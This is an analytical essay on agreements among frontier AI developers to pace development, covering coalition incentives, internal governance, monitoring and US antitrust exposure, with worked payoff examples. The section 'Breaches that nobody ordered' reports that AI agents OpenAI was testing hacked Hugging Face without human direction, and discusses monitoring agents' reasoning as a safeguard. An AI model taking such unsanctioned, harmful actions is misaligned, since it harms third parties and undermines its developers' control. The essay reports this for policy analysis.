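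Members could also pay outsiders to join. In the original example, an outsider loses 1.5 by joining a pact whose members will continue either way. Three members could pay this amount to each of the other three, for a total of 4.5. The payers would then earn 2 each, up from 0.5, and the developers they paid would earn 5 each. This arrangement works only if something binds the payers. Otherwise, a payer could leave and also earn 5, because the remaining two would still come out slightly ahead by continuing to pay.

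An outside sponsor could pay instead, but Segal's model shows why it might buy too little. Suppose a foundation values each developer's restraint at 1.2 and makes each developer a separate offer. Each asks for 1.5, because it will benefit from the others' restraint whether or not it accepts. The foundation buys nothing, although each developer's restraint would cost 2.5 and produce total benefits of 7.2, including those to the developers. In general, Segal finds too little trade when those who don't trade gain from the trades of others. A government that valued each developer's restraint at 2 would pay, though new companies might then apply for payment.

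Gomes's *Multilateral contracting with externalities* gives a more hopeful result for parties that can keep writing and renegotiating contracts. In its model, bargaining has no delays if the deal that includes everyone is also the efficient one. The contrast with Barrett suggests that much depends on what developers can legally offer one another.

Benefits reserved for members can attract developers without cash payments. A benefit worth at least 1.5 to each member would bring in all six developers. Segal confirms that a provider who can exclude those who don't contribute supplies the efficient amount of a public good. Safety is hard to reserve for members because outsiders also gain when a member avoids a disaster. Shared computing power would be easier to reserve.

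A pact could penalise outsiders as well. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions might do this, but he warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate, linked agreements on individual gases. Developers could likewise separate incident reporting, which is a small burden, from limits on capability, so that a developer that rejected the limits would still report its accidents.

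Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, model countries that pollute and invest in green technology. They find that countries have more reason to join a treaty when it can't specify those investments. Most countries prefer to free-ride on a treaty that can. Without such terms, countries face a hold-up problem every time they negotiate, because one that already has good technology can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it. A long agreement avoids this problem, but only large coalitions commit to one. A country that stays out therefore leaves the rest with a short agreement and less investment, and suffers from the extra pollution itself.

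For AI developers, the investment might be in tools for monitoring models. Suppose that when only five developers join, they sign for one year at a time in the hope that the sixth will join later. They spend so little on monitoring that each one's restraint is worth 0.6 instead of 1. The sixth developer would earn 3 outside the agreement and 3.5 inside, so it joins. The other five would still earn 0.5 each without it, which makes the short agreement believable.

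This is an exception to prediction 6, that more verifiable information never hurts. If embedded evaluators made investment in monitoring verifiable, a pact could specify it, and the sixth developer would lose its reason to join. The remedy also depends on investments that take time. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) show that if countries can use a sufficiently cheap clean technology with a short lag, the hold-up problem stops mattering and significant participation isn't feasible. Developers can install some monitoring software in weeks. For the remedy to work, they would also have to believe that the agreement will last a long time, which is difficult if they expect the contest to end soon.

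### What the members' bargain leaves out

Suppose that all six developers join and, as in prediction 8, bargain to the terms that maximise their joint gain. The following figures, in millions of dollars, show what this could mean for an agreement on how long to test each new model.

| Week of testing | Cost to developers | Benefit to developers | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 16 | 40 |
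| Second | 10 | 11 | 28 |
| Third | 10 | 7 | 18 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Fifth | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The developers agree to a two-week pact because they would lose 10 from a third week and gain only 7. If they also counted the public's benefit, the third and fourth weeks would be worthwhile, so the pact is half as long as it should be even though nobody has cheated or bargained badly.

The members may also agree to harmful terms. If they promise to release new models on the same day, they might gain 20 by avoiding price competition while their customers lose 30. A pact that maximised the members' gain would include that promise. Antitrust law determines whether the customers would have a legal claim.

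Segal says in a footnote that his measure of efficiency counts only the contracting parties, and that it has no normative appeal when others, such as final consumers, are affected. In one of his applications, a company tries to buy all the capacity in an industry to raise prices. Each owner would rather hold out and profit from the higher price, so too few may sell. The industry then loses potential profit, but its customers are better off. The same kind of free-riding that keeps a safety pact small can therefore protect the public when the agreement is a cartel.

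In another application, a seller persuades buyers to sign exclusive contracts. Each buyer who signs makes a competitor less likely to enter the market, which harms the other buyers, so too many may sign. Benefits reserved for members of a safety pact could have a similar effect. If large customers bought only from developers with the pact's safety certificate, developers would have a strong reason to join, but members could also shut out a competitor by refusing to certify it.

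### Protecting the public or protecting incumbents

Critics of pacing suspect that its main purpose is to shut out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf regards as the current leader. Amodei wants governments to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the new costs would fall on others. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

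Compliance costs could well favour large firms. If auditors and evaluators cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at the rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026, while a newcomer with revenue of $200 million would pay a quarter. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) makes the same argument more sharply, noting that a $100 million training run is a trivial expense for Anthropic but could ruin a startup. But a rule that covers only runs above $100 million exempts every startup that can't afford one, so the companies most at risk are those just large enough to be covered.

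There is also a good argument that pacing favours followers. If only the leaders slow down, they lose their advantage, as the figures for open-weight models show, and a cartel would be unlikely to choose that outcome. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and a Lawfare analysis reports that he has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

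How a limit affects the leading developer depends on its form. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds, run by a qualified agency, to caps on computing power for capabilities research. A developer with a three-month lead would lose it by waiting three months at a threshold, but would keep it under a limit on the rate of progress. If passing the threshold requires expensive safeguards, however, the richest developers may still pass it first.

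Amodei's case is weaker once governments are involved. A voluntary pact leaves outsiders free to catch up, so its members have a legitimate reason to want the same rules for everyone. In September Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would solve the participation problem, but it would also let the leading companies help write the rules for their competitors. A company trying to protect the public and one trying to protect its position might ask for the same law, so motives are a poor way to judge the law. A better test is whether newcomers face the same published thresholds and whether someone other than the incumbents decides who has met them.

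Karpf proposes instead that the government act as an adversary. In a newsletter summary of his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he predicts that AI companies would slow themselves down if strictly enforced rules made them liable when their products hacked websites. An advantage of liability is that it doesn't require developers to join an agreement. In the testing example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would count the public's benefit as its own and test for four weeks.

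Amodei also says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued, but that liability alone can't ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The largest harms are the hardest for liability to cover, because a developer worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage and so has too little reason to prevent it.

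In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and national governments. Its members would have no commercial reason to stop at two weeks of testing. But a developer could ignore its decision unless a government was willing to enforce it.

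## Companies do not act as single rational parties

In the worked examples, laboratory A compares what it earns by keeping a pact with what it would earn by breaking it, and chooses the option that earns more. A real developer consists of a chief executive, a board, investors and thousands of staff, and increasingly of software that takes actions nobody requested. Treating the developer as one rational party means assuming that it has one set of aims, that its leaders can bind their successors, that it foresees how an agreement will work out, and that it controls its own conduct. These four assumptions can fail separately, and each failure affects a pact differently.

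### What a chief executive can promise

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiation between internally divided governments as a game at two tables. Leaders bargain with each other at one table, and each must get the result accepted at another table at home. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, though it need not involve a vote. For example, ratification fails if unions refuse to cooperate with an agreed austerity programme. A negotiator's win-set is the set of agreements that people at home would accept, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

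Suppose A and B want to set up a joint testing team of 100 engineers and are bargaining over how many A will supply. A's board would approve up to 70. B's board would supply up to 60, so A has to supply at least 40, and both boards would accept any number from 40 to 70. If A's board announces that it will approve no more than 50, the range shrinks to between 40 and 50, and A's chief executive gets a better deal because her board will approve fewer engineers. But if B's board also refuses to supply more than 45, A would have to supply at least 55, which is more than its board will approve, so no deal is possible.

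Staff at an AI company have no formal vote on a pact, but they can leave. Fortune (2026) reported in June that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, days after news that Noam Shazeer was leaving Google. Google had rehired Shazeer in 2024 in a deal that included a reported $2.7 billion to license his startup's technology. If a company will pay that much in a deal to get one researcher back, its chief executive can't safely promise anything that would make several resign.

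The July 2026 statement by employees of frontier companies suggests that many staff would accept some restraint. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories. Mowshowitz quotes an early count, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. A copy of the list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. But someone who wants the option of a slowdown may still object when her own project has to stop.

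Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public adds people whose consent matters. The leaders of a private company can look for investors who would tolerate a slowdown. After a listing, anyone can buy the shares, and holders who dislike the slowdown can sell them and push down the price. Staff who own shares would also lose money. An engineer with $5 million in shares, who may well have signed the July statement, would lose $500,000 if a slowdown cut the price by 10%. Anthropic's corporate form lets its board accept lower profits, but the board still has to keep its staff and raise money for computing power. A listing could also help a little if the company warns investors that it may slow down, since those who object most will probably not buy.

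Governments also have a say, and they disagree with one another. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI-safety laws called on the laboratories to immediately establish a mutually agreed pacing framework. The same month, President Trump rejected calls for regulation and Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an antitrust exemption for the companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

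Because B's actions depend on many people, it can break a promise that its chief executive made sincerely. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to voluntary defection, in which a party could keep its word but prefers not to. In one of his examples, American negotiators agreed during the Kennedy Round of trade talks to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, and Congress failed to ratify the change. If B's board overrules its chief executive and releases a model she had promised to hold back, A has to decide whether to excuse her. If A excuses her, she could get out of a later promise by quietly asking the board to overrule her.

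Internal disagreement can also make a deal easier. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a stimulus of 1% of national product and the United States agreed to decontrol oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government had already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to get it. In his account, the German chancellor privately favoured the stimulus and let other governments push him into it. A head of safety who keeps losing arguments about testing time could use a rival's demand for longer testing in the same way.

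Putnam illustrates the point with a numerical example that is easy to adapt to a laboratory. Suppose that, of the people whose support B's chief executive needs, 45% would accept only a pact on training, another 45% would accept only a pact on releases, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each pact would then have 55% support, so B could offer A a choice. If 90% would accept only a pact on training, B could offer only that one.

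Support can also come from inside a rival company. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic's position on military uses of AI. The Google signers are a tiny share of its workforce, and Axios leaves open whether such workers can persuade their employers to adopt similar limits.

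### Binding the next leaders

A contract binds a company even after the chief executive who signed it leaves, because the company is the party to the contract and a court will enforce it. If a company makes a promise that no court will enforce, the promise lasts only as long as its leaders want to keep it. In February 2025, for instance, Google reversed its own ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance, as Axios notes.

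OpenAI's leadership changed much faster in November 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A developer that had a pact with OpenAI would have dealt with three chief executives in less than a week.

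Those five days also show a limit to prediction 3, that whoever controls the assets decides matters the terms leave open. OpenAI's board had legal control of the company and its models, but the staff could take their skills to Microsoft, and the assets were worth far less without the staff.

Control of OpenAI changed again in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but its stake was only about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. An agreement signed in early 2023 would now depend on a largely different board working under different rules.

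How much turnover can a pact survive? Suppose that in each quarter there is a probability r that new leaders take over B and break the pact without warning. A then earns 2 for one quarter, while it is still holding back, and 6 a quarter in the race that follows. With the payoffs used before and a δ of 0.9, a permanent race is worth 60 to A, so the value of the pact to A is

V = 10 + 0.9 × [(1 − r)V + r(2 + 0.9 × 60)].

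Breaking the pact at once is worth 16 + 0.9 × 60 = 70. V is at least 70 as long as r is no more than about 24%. Laboratories don't change hands nearly that often, so turnover alone would not undermine this pact. If there is also a 20% chance each quarter that the contest ends, A can tolerate an r of only about 12%, or roughly a 40% chance of such a takeover within a year. That is still a lot of turnover, but slow detection would lower the tolerable rate further.

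Divided authority can make a promise weaker or stronger, depending on which decision requires everyone's consent. Suppose three bodies inside B each independently approve a proposal half the time. B holds back a dangerous model one time in eight if all three must agree to hold it back, and seven times in eight if all three must agree to release it.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and stop a release that the company's managers want. OpenAI's promise to a pact would be easier to believe if the company also needed this committee's approval to withdraw. But if the committee blocked a very valuable release, staff might revolt against it, as they did against the board in 2023. A published pact would probably put the committee in a stronger position than that board, because staff would at least know what the committee was defending.

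### How people react to terms and fines

In the usual models, people foresee how they will react to an agreement, and nobody resents an outcome that the contract allows. Hart and Moore dropped this assumption in 2008. They proposed that a contract negotiated under competition becomes a reference point. Neither side feels entitled to anything outside its terms, but each may feel entitled to the outcome it likes best within them. Someone who gets less feels aggrieved and "shades", doing the job in a perfunctory way that no court could penalise. A flexible contract adapts better to events but gives people more to be disappointed about.

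Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this theory on 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, a buyer offered either a rigid contract with a single price or a flexible one, which let the buyer choose a price from a range later. Two sellers competed in an auction that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. A random draw then determined the seller's costs, which were low with a probability of 80% and high otherwise. The rigid contract allowed trade only when costs were low. Finally, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 extra points and reduced the product's value to the buyer by 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

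| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average profit if everyone were selfish and rational | 86 | 93 |
| Buyer's actual average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Share of normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |

Sellers were paid more under flexible contracts but gave worse service. In another version of the experiment, the researchers lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, which left only one possible price when costs were high. The share of normal quality in these high-cost cases rose from 70% to 95%, even though sellers received slightly less.

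A pact that requires "appropriate" testing is a flexible contract. A may expect three weeks of testing from B, see only one week, and respond by doing its own tests half-heartedly. A fixed requirement of ten working days would give A less to resent, but it would be too short or too long for some models.

The terms of a pact, however, don't come from an auction. When the researchers replaced the experiment's auction with random draws from the same prices, the share of normal quality under rigid contracts fell to 84%, and rigid contracts were no longer more profitable for buyers. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* reports a share of only 67% in a slightly different version. Precise terms that a few rivals negotiate among themselves, or with the White House, may therefore prevent less resentment than the main result suggests. Their *How Do Informal Agreements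 and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* does find that the reference-point effect persists when the parties can make informal agreements and renegotiate.

Anonymous students may be a poor guide to how a technology company's board behaves, but their situation is quite close to that of the engineers who test its models. Shading cost a student about a third of a Swiss franc, and no board would run a company on the impulse to shade. An engineer who thinks that the other laboratory is getting away with less work, however, can put in less effort for a week and lose almost nothing.

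Experiments have also tested the message games behind prediction 5, in which one party can challenge another's report and a liar pays a fine. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke retaliation even against people who were right to call for arbitration. In the earlier example, A collected a fine of 10 by exposing B's false report. If B retaliates by withholding safety information that was worth 12 to A, A ends up 2 worse off than if it had said nothing. Once B knows that A will keep quiet for this reason, B can lie without being fined.

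In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) tested Moore and Repullo's procedure itself. The procedure failed to elicit the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. But Fehr, Powell and Wilkening built the desire to retaliate into the theory and used this to design a new message game that achieved high rates of truth-telling. Developers who want to use a message game would be wise to test it on people first.

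Laboratories may also misjudge themselves. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that each one might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. He offers no data, but the suggestion fits what the companies say. Amodei, for example, writes that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed. Suppose each of four laboratories puts the risk of a disaster at 2% if it leads the field and 8% if any of the others does. Each will think that slowing down alone would quadruple the risk, but at most one can be right that it is the safest.

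A joint slowdown that preserves everyone's position avoids that problem, but the bias behind it remains. Hart and Moore worried about informal agreements that depend on circumstances, because each side can persuade itself that the circumstances favour it. If laboratories promise to slow down "when models become dangerous", each may recognise the danger in the others' models before it recognises the danger in its own.

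### Breaches that nobody ordered

A company can also break a pact because its AI systems do something it never told them to do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, while earlier accounts had mentioned one or two. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

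If OpenAI had belonged to a pact that forbade attacks on other companies, the attack on Hugging Face would not have been defection in the ordinary sense, because nobody at OpenAI chose it. But people at OpenAI did make it more likely by choosing to run the tests with weaker safeguards than customers' models have, and without the monitoring of agents' reasoning that the company already used for much of its other work. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

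OpenAI's account also makes it harder to say which facts are observable. One of its teams saw early signs of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what those signs meant. It is therefore hard to say whether "OpenAI" knew, and an outside evaluator who had spoken only to its leaders would have learned little.

This problem will grow as companies hand more work to their models. Axios reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

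If a pact excused every accident, its members could benefit from letting accidents happen. Suppose a pact limits how much research AI systems may do on improving AI. One member, B, tells its agents to make the next model as good as possible and doesn't watch them closely. The agents exceed the limit, and B expresses regret but keeps the better model. Nobody can show that B intended this, and it may not have. The pact could remove the incentive by requiring B to give up whatever it gained, regardless of intent. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily after July when it quarantined the model mainly responsible for the attack.

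Making B give up its gain isn't enough when an accident brings no gain and hurts only other people, as at Hugging Face. Suppose careful supervision costs B 1 a quarter and reduces the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%. Supervision is then worthwhile if B is charged at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 for every accident, whether or not it was at fault, so nobody has to establish how careful it was. At a charge of 15, B expects to lose 1.3 a quarter if it is careful and 1.5 if it isn't. But a careful B still pays in 2% of quarters, which its staff will probably resent, and somebody has to be able to collect the money.

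Alternatively, a pact could regulate what people at the company decide, such as which tests run without monitoring and who can stop them. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An embedded evaluator could check whether they do. Members would then treat a missed alert as a breach even if no harm followed, and would treat an attack that got past every required safeguard as an accident.

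### When the simplification is harmless

Economists know that companies are made up of people but deliberately treat them as single actors. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott defend this approach for contract law in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003). They limit their theory to contracts between firms and assume that those firms want to maximise profits. Firms have commercial reasons to correct the kinds of mistakes that individuals keep making, so evidence about individual psychology does not automatically apply to them. A model that tracked every faction in both companies would also be too complicated to predict much.

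This defence works well for ordinary commercial contracts. A manufacturer that buys steel every month soon learns which terms cost it money, and almost everyone in the company wants cheaper steel. The defence is weaker for AI developers, because they have hardly any experience of agreeing to restrain themselves, and some of their staff and directors care about things other than profit. A developer also can't learn through repeated mistakes if the first one ends the contest.

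Treating a company as one party does no harm when everyone who could block or reverse a decision would make the same choice. We can do this when predicting whether a signatory of the White House Accord will hire an auditor by 31 December, since no important group inside the company has much reason to object. It is riskier when predicting whether B will keep a costly pact. In the basic example, B needs a δ of at least 0.6 to keep the pact. If its investors have a δ of 0.5 and its safety committee has one of 0.8, we can't use the model to predict what B will do until we know who decides. Their disagreement wouldn't matter if both values were above 0.6.

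Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who began by assuming that each state acted as a single party. The top decision-makers were divided in half of their cases, and Snyder and Diesing concluded that understanding the bargaining inside each government significantly improved predictions of the outcome, especially of the least each side would accept.

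## When antitrust law may forbid the agreement

In the software example, laboratories A and B risk, at worst, a court that cannot tell whether the software works. If they agree to slow down their research, a US court might refuse to enforce the agreement and also penalise them for making it. Their customers could sue even if both laboratories kept to the agreement.

The risk comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little. A baker who promises a loaf to one café, for example, can't sell it to another. Courts therefore apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

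### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win a section 1 case, a plaintiff must show that two or more independent parties made an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade across state or national borders. Private plaintiffs who want damages must also show that the violation injured their business or property.

The key element of a violation is the agreement, which can be implied, and in a criminal case prosecutors don't have to show that anyone acted on it. But if A lengthens its tests and B independently decides to copy it, that is only parallel conduct. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat parallel conduct as a violation by itself. Unilateral and parallel promises therefore carry little risk as long as each company really decides for itself. Mutual promises supply the agreement that a plaintiff needs. They are also the only promises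 that resemble the contracts in incomplete-contract theory, so the theory best fits the pacts most likely to be illegal.

Courts judge agreements between competitors by two main tests. Under the per se rule, a judge condemns some types of agreement, such as those that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, without considering their benefits. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, the judge examines an agreement's purpose and effects and weighs its benefits for competition against its harms. Judges sometimes take a "quick look" instead, when anyone with a rudimentary understanding of economics could see the harm. The choice of test could decide a case about a safety pact, because under the per se rule a plaintiff has to prove little beyond the existence of the agreement.

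The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring such a case, though only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses.

### Why a pause looks like a cartel

An output restriction is an agreement among competitors to produce or sell less than they otherwise would, as when oil producers agree to pump less to raise the price. A joint pause by AI developers has the same form, whatever their motive, because they agree to stop developing and releasing products for a time.

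The leading statement on output restrictions comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limit on how many football games its members could televise. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits under the per se rule because such limits are so likely to harm competition. It applied the rule of reason instead because colleges can't offer a football season without agreeing on some rules, such as the number of players on a team, but the association still lost.

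Developers could ask for the exception to the per se rule that courts have made for sport. Courts sometimes decline to apply the rule to agreements of a kind they have rarely seen, and no court has yet ruled on an AI pause. But the developers' argument would be weaker than the one for sport, because a football team needs an opponent that accepts the same rules, while every frontier developer already sells models without a pact. The developers would have to argue that a large enough accident could destroy the market for everyone, which a judge may find speculative.

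Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider arguments about safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. According to Felstead, the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not argue that their industry was an exception. AI developers make much the same argument when they say that racing leads them to test less thoroughly.

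Suppose a pact delays new models, which costs subscribers 30. It also spares customers 10 of damage from unreliable software agents, and spares people who have never bought an AI product 300 of expected harm from engineered viruses. The net benefit is 280. The 10 might count as better product quality, an ordinary commercial benefit. But a judge who follows the engineers' case strictly would leave out the 300, compare 10 with 30, and condemn the pact.

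An unnamed antitrust expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American business lobby, would welcome this strictness. The expert thinks the engineers' case arguably bars courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition, and fears that courts that did so once would soon have to consider every other fashionable social goal. Felstead sees some merit in the opposite argument, that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. The risks of frontier AI are catastrophic, and most of the people who bear them are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers can't rely on that leniency, and they would have to defend years of litigation to find out whether a court would grant it.

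### A joint pause in five steps

The most developed proposal for such a pause is coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in 2023. Felstead summarises it in five steps, which are easier to follow with laboratories named A, B, X and Y.

1. Evaluators test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that B's newest model fails because it gives testers real help with a biological weapon.
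2. B stops training and fine-tuning that model. It also stops developing and deploying similar models and doesn't publish related research.
3. A, X and Y learn of the failure. They also stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes the work only when it reaches set safety thresholds.

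Any company may test its own product, withdraw it and find out what went wrong, so the first, second and fourth steps raise little difficulty. The problem arises when A stops work because B's model failed a test. A's customers then lose a product, or wait longer for it, because of a competitor's test result. A shared condition for resuming work adds to the problem, since A may have to keep its model off the market even when it believes the model is ready.

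Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a laboratory stop. The antitrust exposure shown in the table follows Felstead's assessment.

| Version | What makes A pause | Agreement between rivals | Exposure under section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | None, if A decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with B, X and Y | Explicit | High, with a real risk of per se treatment |
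| Mutual auditor | A's own contract with an auditor that all four use | Arguable | Uncertain, with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None needed | None for obeying the law |

Voluntary pausing is the legally safest option that developers can adopt by themselves, but it gives them the least reason to pause, because a laboratory that holds back alone does worse than if it raced. A contractual pause addresses this problem directly, but it is the version most likely to be illegal.

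The mutual auditor may not avoid the antitrust problem, even though A never signs anything with B. A promises the auditor that it will pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed, and B, X and Y each promise the same. A presumably signs only because the others are signing, so a judge may conclude that the four have agreed with one another through the auditor. The retailer Toys "R" Us similarly persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. A federal appeals court accepted in 2000 that the toy makers had in effect agreed among themselves, partly because each had wanted to know that its competitors would go along.

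The auditor would still improve the developers' position. If it applied objective tests and had no discretion over when a pause began, the developers could argue that the arrangement was a safety standard and that a court should hear their reasons. That argument would be much weaker if the auditor consulted the four laboratories before each decision.

Antitrust law might treat a promise in OpenAI's charter as an agreement, even though OpenAI made it alone. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) argues that the promise to stop competing might count as unilateral, but the promise to assist presumably requires the other project's consent. The clause carries little legal risk for now, largely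 because nobody can say when it would apply. It doesn't define a safety-conscious project and gives only a "typical" trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Rivals can't count on the promise for the same reason.

### Terms that bind are also evidence

Felstead points out that commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection, which make a pact credible, also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A plaintiff would therefore look for them.

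A precise trigger lets A tell whether B should have paused, but it also shows a court exactly when the two agreed to stop competing. If B has to notify A of a failed test, the court will be able to see B's message and A's decision a few days later to delay a product. An evaluator's reports confirm that both laboratories kept the agreement, and a penalty clause makes it hard for either to say it paused independently. In the standard theory, A and B want as much of their agreement as possible to be verifiable because a court will use the proof against whichever of them breaks it, but under antitrust law a court could also use that proof against both of them for keeping the agreement.

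The earlier payoffs show how this affects the decision to cheat. The pact was worth 4 a quarter more to each laboratory than a race, cheating brought in an extra 6, and δ was 0.9. Suppose that lawsuits cost each member x a quarter for as long as the pact lasts, whether or not that member is secretly cheating. The pact is then worth only 4 − x a quarter more than a race. To deter B, the chance p of detecting a breach must satisfy

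p ≥ 6/(9 × (4 − x)).

With no legal cost, this gives the required detection rate of 17% from before. Under a vague pact, developers might avoid lawsuits but detect only 10% of breaches, so the pact would fail. Precise triggers and inspections might raise detection to 50% and legal costs to 1. The pact would then hold, because it needs only 22% detection. If the same terms raised legal costs to 3, the pact would need 67% detection and would fail, leaving the developers no better off than with the vague version.

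A defector can also benefit from exposing the others, because a long-standing Justice Department policy lets the first company that reports a criminal cartel escape prosecution. B could cheat, report the pact and leave A to face the charges. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal cases for secret price-fixing and similar schemes, so this danger is remote for a published pact but would be serious for a private understanding.

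Precise terms also help the developers legally if a court applies the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. To defend a pause, they would want to show that it covers only the dangerous models, ends when the danger does, and leaves no room for decisions about prices or release dates that are unrelated to safety. They can show this only if the terms are clear. A judge would have good reason to distrust a promise to slow down "as appropriate", since four competitors could use it to justify almost any delay. So a developer should want detailed terms if it expects the rule of reason, and vague terms or none if it expects the per se rule. For now, nobody can say which test a court would choose.

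### The subscribers' lawsuit

The question reached a court within a week of Amodei's September essay. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their single claim under section 1 is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

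*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public, whereas most cartel cases depend on uncovering a secret. By their account, Amodei proposed the agreement in an essay on the morning of 12 September, and Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman then agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress should be slower than it could be.

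The complaint also alleges that company representatives had been meeting privately and regularly in a working group since July. It cites OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

The public statements look like weak proof of an agreement to slow down, since letting in embedded evaluators does not limit what anyone develops or sells. The working group could be more damaging, because if the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand its records and look for any sign that one company made its pace depend on another's. The four companies' promises could thus be specific enough to get them sued even though they are too loose to bind them.

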